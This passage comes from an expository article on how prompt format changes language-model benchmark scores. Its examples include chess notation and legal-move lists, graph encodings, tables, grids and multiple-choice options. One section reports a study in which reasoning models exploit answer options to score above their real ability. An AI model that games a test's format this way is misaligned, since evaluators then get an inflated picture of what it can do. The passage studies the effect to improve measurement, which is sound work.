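| | Story | 56.7 | 68.3 | 65.0 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | Plain | 60.0 | 40.0 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| | Story | 53.3 | 43.3 | 46.7 | 48.3 |

Judging from the percentages, each of these scores is based on about 60 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of more than six points. DeepSeek's drop from 96.6% to 91.5% in the plain version is a difference of three questions. But chance can't explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite solved 13.3% of the plain problems with random numbers and 68.3% of the same problems told as stories. Yuan and colleagues expected realistic stories to make the problems harder, but for this model they made the problems easier under every naming scheme. The score counts only exact final answers, so the low score on the plain version could mean that the model misread the problems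 or that it answered in a form the grader rejected.

The column for mixed names should be read separately from the others because an alias gives one node two names. The model then has the extra task of working out that both names refer to the same node before it can rebuild the graph. The other three schemes only replace one set of names with another.

Giving the model a solver helps separate misreading from miscalculation. In another of their experiments, models could write the graph in a fixed form and have a program run the algorithm. For Qwen3 4B Instruct, this raised accuracy from 1.9% to 71.3% on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. Most of the model's failures on that problem must have been in calculation, since it had extracted enough from the text for the program to succeed. On shortest paths, its accuracy fell from 53.1% to 48.1%.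 The solver does that calculation perfectly, so the remaining errors must come from reading the problem, writing the graph down or using the tool. Yuan and colleagues also inspected shortest-path transcripts and concluded that most failures occurred when the models turned the text into a graph.

### Chess boards

FEN and the drawn board differ in both structure and syntax. Here is the third rank of the earlier example position in three versions:

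```
FEN:          5N2
Spaced FEN:   5 N 2
Grid:         . . . . . N . .
```

In plain FEN, the tokeniser may merge a run of pawns such as "pppp" into a single token, and the model must have learned that this token represents four squares. Spaces between the characters usually prevent this, but only the grid also shows each of the five empty squares.

The three versions may have scored similarly at the start of *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* because Qwen2.5 7B was weak at chess, rather than because the format doesn't matter. The researchers considered the model too weak for reinforcement learning and first had to train it on examples. A model that seldom finds a good move can't do much worse in one format than in another. The researchers chose the grid after reading some of the model's answers and used it for all training and evaluation, so their final scores don't show how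 well the trained model would play from FEN. G1's trouble with unfamiliar graph formats suggests that the trained model could play considerably worse from FEN.

A model strong enough to evaluate positions allows a better comparison, but the choice of positions still matters. Hu and colleagues compared FEN with prose using positions from the first 8 to 20 half-moves of real games, when neither side usually has a large advantage. A program that answered 0 every time would have been perfectly consistent across the two formats without reading either. GPT-5.1, the most consistent of the six models, was also more accurate than consistency requires, since its evaluations of the FEN versions differed from Stockfish's by only 112 centipawns on average. Grok 4.1 Fast, the least consistent, was off by 533. Sharper positions would still have tested GPT-5.1's reading of the two formats more severely.

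### Is a rotated board the same problem?

Turning a board by 180 degrees might seem to be another change of format, but it produces a different position. Suppose that White has a king on e1 and a rook on a1, and Black has only a king on e8. The rotation sends these pieces to d8, h8 and d1:

```
Original:  4k3/8/8/8/8/8/8/R3K3 w - - 0 1
Rotated:   3K3R/8/8/8/8/8/8/3k4 w - - 0 1
```

The piece-placement field in the second line is the first line's field written backwards. Kings and rooks move the same way in every direction, so the two positions are equally good for White. But the answers to other questions change. White can give check by moving the rook to a8 in the original position and to h1 in the rotated one, so a test that asked for the best move would have to rotate the answer key as well.

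Rotating a board with pawns on it can even change the position's value. A white pawn on e2 is six squares from promotion, but the rotation puts it on d7, one square away. Hu and colleagues therefore used positions without pawns, but in 223 of the 500 pairs the original had castling rights that its rotated version lacked. As with their mirrored boards, the claim that those pairs are equivalent depends on Stockfish, whose evaluations of the two positions had to be within 80 centipawns of each other.

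The six models evaluated between 1.6% and 10.6% of the pairs consistently. The unusual pawnless positions can't fully explain this, because the models declined 1,367 of 3,000 requests to evaluate the rotated versions, compared with 355 of 3,000 for the originals. In 1,324 of the 1,367 refusals, they described the position as illegal or impossible. In one of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that White had kings on both d1 and e1.

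Hu and colleagues suggest that the models depend on the usual layout of a FEN string, which starts with Black's home rank and ends with White's. In 444 of the 500 rotated positions, the white king is on one of the two ranks where Black's pieces normally begin. If a model partly infers a piece's colour from its place in the string, it could easily mistake a black king near the end for a white one.

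The result shows that the models have trouble with unfamiliar arrangements of pieces and probably misread them. It is weaker evidence about FEN as a notation, because the positions were in FEN both before and after the rotation. To change only the format, an evaluator can draw the board from Black's side and rotate the file and rank labels with it. Every piece keeps its square, so pawns and castling cause no difficulty and the same answer key applies.

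### Tables

A table can change its format more thoroughly than a chess position, because most readers of tables are used to several notations. Here is a shop's stock in CSV (comma-separated values), Markdown and JSON, followed by its last row in HTML and LaTeX:

```
item,price,stock
lamp,12,3
chair,45,0

| item  | price | stock |
|-------|-------|-------|
| lamp  | 12    | 3     |
| chair | 45    | 0     |

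[{"item": "lamp", "price": 12, "stock": 3},
 {"item": "chair", "price": 45, "stock": 0}]

<tr><td>chair</td><td>45</td><td>0</td></tr>

chair & 45 & 0 \\
```

To find out how many chairs are in stock, a reader of the CSV version has to see that "stock" is the third heading and take the third value in the row for chairs. This is easy with three columns but requires careful counting with thirty. The JSON version puts "stock" right beside the 0, but it repeats every heading in every row. Markdown, HTML and LaTeX also depend on position, though they use more markup than CSV to separate cells.

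The formats also differ in what they can express. JSON distinguishes the number 7 from the text "007", but plain CSV does not. HTML and LaTeX allow a heading to span several columns, while in CSV the evaluator has to repeat the heading or leave cells empty. A comparison should therefore start with simple tables that can be converted in both directions without losing information, and add merged headings later as a separate condition.

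Herbst and colleagues tested edge lists, which are two-column tables, in four kinds of syntax: the benchmark's plain text, JSON, and the code used by two Python libraries, NetworkX and PyG. Qwen 7B did best with JSON, which gave its highest score on 24 of the 49 tasks. G1 7B did best with the plain text it had seen in training, on 28 tasks. For gpt-oss-20B, JSON and NetworkX were the best formats, while gpt-oss-120B averaged 88% with every format except PyG. No ranking of the first three formats holds for all the models, so whether JSON works better than plain text depends on the model.

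PyG did badly across the board. Its code lists the table column by column, so the four-node graph looks like this:

```
[[1, 2, 1, 3, 3, 4],
 [2, 1, 3, 1, 4, 3]]
```

To find the other end of an edge, the reader has to count to the edge's position in the first row and then to the same position in the second. Herbst and colleagues suspect that this counting explains the low scores. But their PyG prompts also listed each edge in both directions, unlike the plain text, JSON and NetworkX versions, and doubled edges had lowered the models' scores even in ordinary edge lists. An evaluator could separate the two possible causes by writing the doubled edges as pairs in one version and as columns in another.

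Any table can be arranged this way. The shop's stock could be written as `{"item": ["lamp", "chair"], "price": [12, 45], "stock": [3, 0]}`, which is valid JSON but makes the reader match values by position across lists. Switching between rows and columns may therefore matter more than switching between JSON and CSV, and a study that reports only the format's name would not show this effect.

### Grids

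In a grid, the position of a cell carries much of the meaning. The puzzles of ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, show a few pairs of coloured grids and ask the solver to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. An evaluator can write a diagonal line of three cells of colour 3 in several ways:

```
Rows of digits:   0 0 3
                  0 3 0
                  3 0 0

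Nested lists:     [[0, 0, 3], [0, 3, 0], [3, 0, 0]]

Coordinates:      3 at (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1); size 3 by 3
```

The list of coordinates makes it easy to count the coloured cells, or to move them all down by one by adding 1 to each row number. A reader would probably prefer the rows for seeing whether a shape encloses an empty region, because the list doesn't mention the empty cells. Writing the grid by rows keeps horizontal neighbours adjacent in the text but puts vertical neighbours a whole row apart, and writing it by columns reverses this. An image avoids the choice of direction but requires vision, so a difference between text and image results can reflect how well the model sees as well as how it handles the notation.

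The adjacency matrices in the graph experiments give some evidence about how well models read text grids. To say whether an edge joins two nodes, the model has to read one cell. When graphs were written as matrices instead of edge lists, accuracy on these questions fell from 96.4% to 83.0% for Qwen 7B and from 100% to 80.0% for G1 7B. Because the answer is yes or no, a model that scores about 80% may be guessing on many of the questions. The accuracy of gpt-oss-20B fell only from 100% to 98.0%. It is larger than the other two models and reasons before answering, and the comparison can't show which of these made the difference. These results don't apply directly to ARC, because neighbouring cells often form a shape in a puzzle but have no special connection in an adjacency matrix.

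The harness can also change the score, whatever the notation. ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the series, places a model in interactive environments, so the model's score depends on a long sequence of observations and actions. Suppose a model scored 60% with one harness and 97% with another that differed only in context management, which determines which earlier observations and notes the model can still see when it chooses an action.

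This 37-point difference should be kept separate from the format effects above. If one harness keeps a summary of what the model has learned and the other drops it, the model has different information when it decides, however each grid is written. To measure the effect of notation in such a benchmark, an evaluator has to keep the harness fixed, including its rules for shortening the history. Otherwise, a more compact notation can change the result indirectly by letting more of the history fit into the prompt.

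### Choosing formats and spotting a misread input

The evaluator should start with the format the model will receive in use and add one that presents the same information more explicitly. For chess, these could be FEN and a labelled grid, and for tables, CSV and row-by-row JSON. Further versions are most informative if each changes only one thing. For example, the evaluator could write each graph as a sorted edge list, a shuffled edge list and an adjacency list, using the original node names and then random ones. Comparing results across these six prompts per item lets the evaluator separate the effects of names, order and structure.

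Random names are especially important if the model may have trained on the benchmark or on problems from the same generator. For each format, the questions should also include at least one that the format makes easy, such as counting edges or listing neighbours. Otherwise the average score mainly reflects which format happened to suit the chosen task. A small pilot is also worth running, because scores can't differ much between formats if the model fails or solves nearly every item.

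When a score drops in one format, the transcripts often show whether the model misread the input. The model may mention a piece or an edge that doesn't exist, or treat two names for the same place as two places. A total that is exactly twice the right answer suggests that the model counted each edge twice, and an evaluation with the right size but the wrong sign suggests that it confused White with Black. If the model writes out the graph before solving it, the evaluator can run a solver on that version. If the solver's answer matches the model's wrong answer, the model misread the graph but correctly solved the version it wrote down.

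Models don't always give such signs. On the rotated chess positions, several models often complained about impossible boards, whereas GPT-5.1 usually just gave a number. It gave ordinary scores to both positions in 366 of the 500 pairs, and in 352 of those the two scores differed by more than 300 centipawns. From a number alone, an evaluator can't tell whether the model misread the board or read it correctly and judged it badly, so the evaluator has to ask the model separately to list the pieces.

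A model can also misread the input and still answer correctly. Yuan and colleagues trained a model to write out each graph for a solver, and scored its graphs as well as its answers. In one version of the training, which rewarded only correct answers in a valid form, the model's lists of edges were about 95% accurate on a measure that penalises both missing and invented edges, but only 63.1% of its graphs were right in every detail. It answered 84.7% of the questions correctly, so if the two figures cover the same questions, it answered at least a fifth of the questions correctly from a faulty graph. This can easily happen because a wrong distance on one road doesn't matter if the shortest route runs elsewhere.

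When the researchers also rewarded the model for recovering the graph, it recovered 97.3% of the graphs exactly and got 96.8% of the answers right. The gain in accuracy suggests that misread graphs had caused many of the earlier errors. An evaluator can't retrain every model under test, but can score the written graph separately from the answer, and should count a graph as correctly read only if all of it is right.

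## Listing the possible actions or leaving the model to work them out

The position and the rules already determine the legal moves, so listing them saves a model work without adding information. Without the list, the model has to trace each piece's path across the board, as in the earlier example, and also rule out any move that exposes its own king.

The list also helps in less obvious ways. It shows what an answer should look like, so a model is less likely to write "knight to c6" when the grader expects b8c6. It reveals part of the position, since every move on it starts from a square that holds one of the player's own pieces. And it makes lucky guesses more likely. If position $i$ has $n_i$ legal moves and the grader accepts $g_i$ of them, a program that picks at random from the list will on average score

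$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{g_i}{n_i}$$

over $N$ positions. With 30 legal moves and one accepted answer, that is about 3%. With three accepted answers it is 10%, and the random program that Liu and colleagues tested scored 14.8%, presumably because some of their positions had far fewer than 30 legal moves.

### Finding a legal move and choosing a good one

A good move has to be legal, so the chance that a model plays one splits exactly into two factors:

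$$P(\text{good}) = P(\text{legal}) \times P(\text{good} \mid \text{legal})$$

In an invented example, a model sees 100 positions without a list and gives a legal move in 60 of them and a good move in 30, so its score is 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30. With the list, it gives a legal move in 95 positions and a good move in 38, so its score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The score rises by about a quarter, but the second factor, the share of legal moves that are good, falls from 0.50 to 0.40, as if the list had made the model worse at choosing moves.

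A likelier explanation is that the second factor now covers different positions. If the model still finds the same 30 good moves, it chose well in 8 (23%) of the 35 additional positions where it made a legal move. Those positions are probably harder, since the model couldn't find a legal move in them without the list. To see whether the list changed the model's judgement, the evaluator should compare its choices with and without the list in positions where it moved legally both times.

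A program that picked at random from 30 moves in each of those 35 positions would have found about one good move. The model found 8, so it had some ability to judge moves there that the test without a list could not detect.

Differences in how often a model's moves are legal add up over a whole game. Suppose a model has three attempts at each move and forfeits the game if all three are illegal. If 60% of its attempts are legal, independently of one another, it fails three times in a row on 6.4% of its moves and would get through 40 moves without forfeiting in only 7% of games. With 90% legal attempts, it would do so in 96% of games.

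### Whole games with the list on request

Kolasani and colleagues had models play Black against a random opponent. The models could request the board and the list of legal moves. For each move, the software started a new conversation with no record of the game so far. A game that reached 100 moves was a draw.

The researchers included the list because they thought models couldn't yet play consistently without it and the scores would have clustered near the bottom. Even with the list, 35 models scored zero. The stronger models then played a chess engine with adjustable strength. The best, o3 at low reasoning effort, reached an estimated rating of 758, compared with an average of 611 for Chess.com users. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

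The researchers also varied the setup for o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini, and the table adds the other settings to the three described earlier. Each score comes from 30 games, with draws counting half:

| Setting | What changed | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Board and legal moves on request | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Board always shown | Board in the prompt | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Legal moves always shown | List in the prompt | 68.3 | 93.3 |
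| Both always shown | Moving is the only action left | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| Letters | Letters and dots replace chess symbols on the board | 63.3 | 88.3 |
| FEN | FEN replaces the drawn board | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| No legal moves | FEN replaces the board, and the list is unavailable | 36.7 | 86.7 |
| Earlier moves | The prompt includes the game so far | 75.0 | 76.7 |
| Earlier moves, both shown | As above, with moving the only action | 66.7 | 95.0 |
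| White | The model plays White | 78.3 | 83.3 |

Both models did worse without the list than they did with the list and a FEN board. o4-mini lost 8.3 points and Grok 3 Mini lost 26.7. The FEN row is the right comparison because the researchers also replaced the drawn board with FEN when they removed the list. They explain in an appendix that the drawn board leaves out the castling rights and the en passant square. In the main text, they interpret o4-mini's score of 86.7 without the list as an improvement because it is 13.3 points above the standard setting, which uses the drawn board.

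If all 30 games ended in a win or a loss, a score of $p$ would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{30}}$$

which is about 8 points for a score of 73.3%. Draws make the true error smaller, because a result of one half is never far from the average. In a larger set of 74 standard games, o4-mini drew 41, and 30 games with that mixture of results would have a standard error of less than 5 points. The next table gives each difference in standard errors, first as if there were no draws and then with as many draws as the scores allow:

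| Comparison | Model | Difference | No draws | Most draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard to FEN | o4-mini | +21.7 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| | Grok 3 Mini | +1.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Standard to list always shown | o4-mini | +20.0 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| | Grok 3 Mini | +6.7 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| FEN to FEN without list | o4-mini | −8.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| | Grok 3 Mini | −26.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| Standard to FEN without list | o4-mini | +13.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
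| | Grok 3 Mini | −25.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

Grok 3 Mini's drop in score without the list is probably real, while o4-mini's could easily be due to chance. A score of 36.7% means Grok 3 Mini lost at least eight more games than it won, whereas it lost only about one of its 52 standard games. An opponent that moves at random seldom delivers checkmate, so most of the new losses were probably forfeits after invalid moves.

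o4-mini did better when the list was always in its prompt, and it must have done so by winning more of the games that it would otherwise have drawn. It forfeited none of its 74 standard games, so the list can't have helped by preventing forfeits. Nearly all the points it dropped came from draws, about half of them in games that reached the move limit.

It is hard to tell how much of that gain came from the list itself, because putting it in the prompt also removed one of the three actions and shortened the conversation. When the researchers moved the board into the prompt in the same way, a change that adds no list, o4-mini gained 10 points. Removing the list also changes the interface, and it takes nothing away from a model that never requests the legal moves. The evaluator should therefore record how often each model requests the list, as Kolasani and colleagues did.

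The error messages also make the settings harder to compare. In every setting, when a model tried an illegal move, the software replied with the current position in FEN. A model that was supposed to play from a drawing could therefore receive the FEN after a mistake, and a model without the list of legal moves still learned which of its attempts were illegal.

DeepSeek-R1's results illustrate the two factors in real games. It won seven of its 30 games, drew five and forfeited 18, for a score of 31.7%. That is the product of the share of games it finished (40%) and its score in those games (79%). Preventing the forfeits would probably not have raised its overall score to 79%. A quick win leaves fewer chances to forfeit, so easy games are likely to be overrepresented among those it finished.

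Kolasani and colleagues came close to testing this. They had DeepSeek-R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1-mini propose replies, and another model from the GPT-4.1 family write the final one. The combination finished every game and scored 62.9%. The other models may also have changed the quality of the moves, but the result fits the idea that DeepSeek-R1 could play much better than it scored on its own.

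They also found that some models chose illegal moves even after requesting the legal ones, so an evaluator still has to measure legality when the list is present. Adding the earlier moves cut o4-mini's rate of serious blunders from 11.2% to 1.6% of its moves but raised its score by only about three points. Results against a random opponent are therefore a coarse measure of play, and the legality and quality of individual moves would show more clearly what a list changes.

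### Training with and without the list

A list of possible actions can also determine whether a model learns anything from training. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen and Llama models on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and the training makes the better attempts more likely. A separate chess network scored each move by the estimated chance of winning after it.

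The prompt gave the position in FEN and listed all the legal moves. Models trained this way solved at best 25% to 30% of 10,000 new puzzles, where they had to find every move of the solution. The researchers repeated the training for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B without the list of legal moves, and neither model made meaningful progress.

Hwang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models knew little about chess. The result does suggest that the models seldom found legal moves by themselves, but it is weaker evidence about how well they could choose among legal moves. The training method compares the rewards of eight attempts at the same position. If only one attempt in a hundred is legal, about 92% of these groups of eight will contain no legal move. If all illegal moves earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from those groups, even if it could choose well among legal moves.

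In another test, which bears more directly on judgement, the researchers gave untrained models a position and two candidate moves and asked for the better one. The three versions already tuned to follow instructions scored between 52.0% and 53.7%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, so they could hardly tell a good move from a bad one even when given both. The versions without that tuning scored between 12.7% and 42.7%, so far below 50% that many of their answers were probably unusable.

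Giving the model a list of legal moves can also hide that it misread the board. In one of the paper's examples, a trained Qwen2.5 7B referred to "two queens and the rook on the first rank", but the position had one queen and White had no rook. The model then chose Qxd5 from the list, which gives up the queen for a pawn, when Qxd4 would have won a rook for nothing. Because Qxd5 is legal, the mistake looks like poor judgement. Without the list, a model this confused might well have given an illegal move, and the evaluator would have had a reason to suspect a reading problem.

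### Hints in the notation

The moves in that example are in standard algebraic notation (SAN), which names the piece and the square it goes to. SAN also marks a capture with "x", a check with "+" and checkmate with "#". UCI notation has none of these marks, so a list in SAN gives the model information it would otherwise have to work out, such as which moves give check or checkmate.

In another example from Hwang and colleagues, the notation reveals the winning move. The list gives White's 44 legal moves and marks four of them as checks and one, Qg7#, as checkmate. In UCI notation, the winning move would be g6g7, with no mark for checkmate, and it would be one of 16 queen moves starting with g6. Their trained Qwen2.5 3B chose Qg7#, although its reasoning put the black king in the centre of the board when it was in the corner. One answer can't show whether the mark guided the choice, but a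 program that ignored the board and looked for "#" would also have solved the puzzle.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VAM*, used UCI notation in their chess training to avoid these hints. The hints may also explain why Hwang and colleagues' models learned much less when moves were in UCI than when they were in SAN. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the reason is that SAN is more common in pretraining text. That may be right, but switching from SAN to UCI also removed the hints, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

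A third list, in SAN but without "+" and "#", would help separate the two explanations because it would look almost as familiar as ordinary SAN. If accuracy fell most of the way to the UCI level, the marks probably accounted for much of the gap between SAN and UCI. The evaluator could then remove "x" as well, though the piece letters would still reveal what stands on some squares.

A simple program that uses only the list is also a useful baseline. It could choose a checkmate if the list marks one, otherwise a check, then a capture, then a random move. If it scores well above random choice, the list reveals information about the answers. The evaluator should also shuffle the list, for the same reason as answer options in question answering, and leave out positions with only one legal move.

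The list doesn't have to include every legal move. Zhang and colleagues gave their models a set of allowed moves, which could omit some legal ones, and penalised any answer outside it. If no attempt in a group found the best move, they removed the moves already tried from the set and asked again. This forced the models to try something new, and they learned to solve more puzzles than with ordinary training.

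An evaluator could also use shorter lists to keep the score from guessing the same in every position. If every list has five moves and one is correct, guessing scores 20%, however many legal moves there are. The difficulty then depends on the four wrong moves, since a model can reject an obvious blunder more easily than a move nearly as good as the best one.

### Actions in a simulated house

Lists of actions also matter outside chess. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, a model might have to heat an apple and put it in a bin by giving one command at a time. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B there with and without a list of the commands available at each step. The prompt without the list still gave templates such as "heat (object) with (receptacle)", but the model had to fill in the exact names and work out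 which commands were currently possible.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether training a model to predict the result of an action also makes it better at acting. One version of the model earned rewards for predicting the true result, another for predicting a result taken from an unrelated situation, and a third at random. The table gives the percentage of attempts that completed the task within 30 steps, and the percentage of steps in which the environment carried out no action:

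| Training | Success, list | Success, no list | Failed steps, list | Failed steps, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.48 | 0.02 | 63.3 | 98.4 |
| True results | 37.30 | 8.95 | 19.4 | 65.3 |
| Unrelated results | 34.55 | 14.52 | 14.3 | 49.6 |
| Random rewards | 30.41 | 14.34 | 19.5 | 55.7 |

Without the list, only 1.6% of the untrained model's steps had any effect. That is about one successful action per two attempts at a task, and even heating an apple and throwing it away takes several successful actions. The model's near-zero success rate is therefore very weak evidence of how well it can plan. With the list, the same model completed 56.2% of the tasks at least once in 64 attempts. Choosing actions at random from the list might also complete some tasks in 64 attempts, so this figure would be easier to interpret alongside the score of a program that did so.

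The model may have failed partly because it didn't write object names correctly. ALFWorld numbers its objects, as in "heat apple 1 with microwave 1", and a failed step could mean an unreadable reply, a command in the wrong form or an action that was impossible at the time. The untrained model's reasoning mentioned an object it had seen by its full name, including the number, in 45.6% of steps with the list of possible commands and 7.5% without it. Testing a prompt that gave all the names but not the possible commands would show how much of the difficulty came from naming objects.

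This sort of list can contain hints too. A command to heat the apple appears only when the model can heat it, so its presence confirms that the earlier steps worked. The command also repeats words from the task, so a model could make progress by choosing whichever command most resembled its instructions, even if it knew little about how a kitchen works.

The list even changed which kind of training looked best. The model that learned from true results came first of the three trained versions with the list and last without it. With the list, it led the next version by just 2.75 points, and the researchers seem to have trained each version only once. In an earlier study they cite, three runs of the same kind of training averaged 32.6%, plus or minus 2.1 points, so a second run could easily have changed the order with the list. The gap of more than five points without the list, which an evaluator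 testing only with the list would have missed, is harder to put down to chance.

### Puzzles without a list

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) is a more recent test that requires models to find the moves themselves. It has 100 positions, each with a single best move according to Stockfish. The model receives only the FEN line and answers with the starting and destination squares. Each source game began with six random moves by each side, so the positions are unlikely to be in a model's training data.

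When the benchmark came out in December 2025, the best model scored less than 40%. That score predates the models of 2026, so it is a poor guide to what the strongest ones can do now. The puzzles are also hard for people. Epoch AI gave 20 puzzles each to five players rated 1700 to 2400, and they scored between 40% and 75%. Strong players rarely try an illegal move, so nearly all their errors must have come from choosing the wrong legal move.

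Some of a model's errors may be illegal moves instead. Suppose two models each solve 38 of the 100 puzzles, but one always gives a legal move and the other does so in only 50 positions. The second model chooses the best move in 76% of the positions where it moves legally, about the same rate as the best human players, though those 50 positions may be the easier ones. An evaluator can get these figures by checking whether each recorded answer is legal, without running the models again.

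Adding a list of moves in UCI notation would then show how the second model does in the other 50 positions. A list in SAN would reveal less about the best move here than in many puzzle collections, because Epoch AI left out positions where the best move simply captures an undefended piece or a more valuable one. But SAN would still mark any move that gives check or checkmate.

Evaluators would again need to count missing answers separately, because a model without the list may write more and run out of tokens more often. An outside audit in October 2026 found that several configurations of Claude had frequently used up their token budgets without giving a move. Epoch AI's revised version, released the same month, asks a model that runs out of tokens to answer immediately at its lowest reasoning effort. The evaluator then has a move to grade, but it may be worse than the one the model would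 have found with more tokens.

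## Asking for the same answer in a different form

Multiple-choice options help a model in much the same ways as a list of legal moves, but they also add information, because the question doesn't determine which wrong answers the test's writer will choose. The multiple-choice and open versions of a question are therefore not informationally equivalent.

### What the options give away

Suppose a test asks for 47 × 86. Without options, the model has to multiply. If the options are 3,956, 4,042, 4,128 and 4,135, it can find the answer by elimination, because the product must end in 2 (7 × 6 = 42) and only 4,042 does. On a question of fact, it may instead recognise the answer, as when it can't recall who wrote a novel but picks the author's name out of four. If it can do neither, it can still guess and be right a quarter of the time.

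Evaluators often correct for guessing. If a model knows a share $s$ of the answers and picks at random among $k$ options for the rest, its accuracy $A$ will be $s + (1-s)/k$. Solving for $s$ gives the chance-corrected score:

$$s=\frac{A-1/k}{1-1/k}$$

With four options, an accuracy of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 60%. With ten options it becomes 67%.

The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers and can rule out two of the four options on each of the remaining questions. It will get half of those right, for a total score of 70%, which the formula will again correct to 60%. The correction removes the benefit of blind guessing but not the benefit of elimination, so a corrected score can still be well above what the model could score without seeing the options.

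### Options before or after the reasoning

In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested how much multiple-choice options help models by changing when the models saw them. They used 27 models and questions from 15 benchmarks. In one version, a model reasoned about the question and answered without seeing any options. In another, it saw the question and options together and then reasoned. In a third, it reasoned and answered freely, then saw the options and had to choose a letter immediately.

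All the models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they had no options. Guessing explains only part of this. A model that answers half the questions without options should score 62.5% with four options if it guesses the other half. If it scores 90%, the options account for another 27.5 points, which Raman and colleagues call exploitation. Among the questions that reasoning models answered correctly just when given options, only about 23% were cases where the model made a small slip and then picked the option nearest to its own answer.

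Some of the gap may come from grading. A program compared numbers and formulas, but other free answers had to match the stored answer, so a correct answer in different words could fail. The researchers removed questions whose stored answers the grading program couldn't read, but the program might still have rejected a model's phrasing of a correct answer.

Showing the options at the end helps because choosing a letter doesn't depend on wording. Raman and colleagues counted a question as correct if either the free answer or the letter was right, and adjusted for what each model could score from the options alone. All but one of the models still did better when they could reason with the options in view. The comparison could not include most models trained for reasoning, because they can't choose a letter without reasoning again. The Qwen3 models were eligible because users can switch off their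 reasoning for the last step.

The researchers also showed the models only the options, without the question. Qwen3 32B scored 13 points above guessing across the benchmarks. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge whose questions normally have two options, all but one of the reasoning models were right more than 80% of the time without seeing the question. An evaluator can run this check on any multiple-choice test. It serves the same purpose as the program that picks chess moves from the list without looking at the board.

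A further test replaced one option in every question with a statement that no other option was correct. The statement replaced the right answer in a quarter of the four-option questions and a wrong answer in the rest. Most models' scores fell by 2 to 15 points. When the right answer was missing, the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 correctly chose the statement only 58% of the time. Many of its correct choices on ordinary questions may therefore have depended on the right answer being listed.

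"Exploitation" is a harsh word for some of what models do with answer options. If a question asks for the whole number that, added to its own cube, makes 1,342, a model can try each option and find that 11 works, since 1,331 + 11 = 1,342. This is sound mathematics, and many students would do the same, but it doesn't show that the model could have found the answer without the options. The score with options is therefore the right one for measuring whether a model can check proposed solutions, but it is too high if the model will have to find solutions by itself.

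### News stories and lists of authors

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap in chatbots that could search the web. The test mostly used questions with five options, but it also asked the questions about one day's stories without options. Across 850 pairs of answers from six chatbots, accuracy was 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without, depending on which of three language models did the grading. All three graders agreed on 805 of the 850 answers given without options, so differences between graders can't explain much of the drop.

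Correcting for chance lowers the multiple-choice score to 83.6%, still about 13 points above the others. If the chatbots also chose correctly whenever they could answer without options, they must have picked the right option in about 55% of the cases where they couldn't, compared with 20% for blind guessing.

Because these chatbots search the web, the options may have helped them find the answer as well as recognise it. A name or figure among the options can serve as a search term. The options can also make a question more precise. In the main study, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources said 10 to 12%. A chatbot that finds only the English-language figure has no reason to doubt it when the question is open, but may look further if that figure isn't among the options.

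The six chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats, so multiple choice alone would have identified the best one. But it would have understated the differences between some of them. GPT-4o mini lost 22 points when the options were removed and Grok 4 lost 13, so the gap between them grew by about nine points.

The gap can be much larger when a model has to rely on memory. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave GPT-4o the titles and years of 9,108 academic papers and asked who wrote them. They scored each list by dividing the number of correct names by the number of different names in the model's list and the true list combined. For papers with at most two citations, the average score was below 2%. They then asked the model to choose the right list of authors from four complete lists, three of which came from other papers in the same field. On the same rarely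 cited papers, it chose correctly about 84% of the time, or 79% after correction for chance.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that most recall failures are failures to retrieve what the model has stored. That may be right, but a model could also choose the right list without having stored anything about the paper. "Medicine" is a broad field, so if the title concerns kidney transplants and the model associates a name on the right list with kidney research, it can pick that list even if it has never encountered the paper.

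The researchers therefore made the wrong lists harder to reject. In one version, each wrong list contained all but one of the true authors, and the model did about as well as before. This result is less reassuring than it looks, because such lists can give the answer away. Suppose the authors are Adams, Baker and Cole, and the wrong lists each replace a different one:

```
A. Adams, Baker, Cole
B. Adams, Baker, Dunn
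C. Adams, Evans, Cole
D. Ford, Baker, Cole
```

Dunn, Evans and Ford each appear in only one list, and list A is the only list without such a name. Someone who has never heard of the authors can pick list A for that reason. Replacing the same author in every wrong list would remove the clue.

In the other version, a wrong list replaced an author with someone who had worked with the paper's first author. Accuracy fell but stayed far above chance. This is better evidence that the model knew something about the particular paper, since associating names with the topic or the research group would help much less. Testing the model without the title would give a useful baseline, as testing without the question did for Raman and colleagues.

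### Whether training closes the gap

If a model answers correctly in one format and not in another, training it on several formats might make its answers more consistent. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false statements, fill-in-the-blank sentences and open questions. They worded each version in three ways and counted a format as solved if the model got at least two of the three right.

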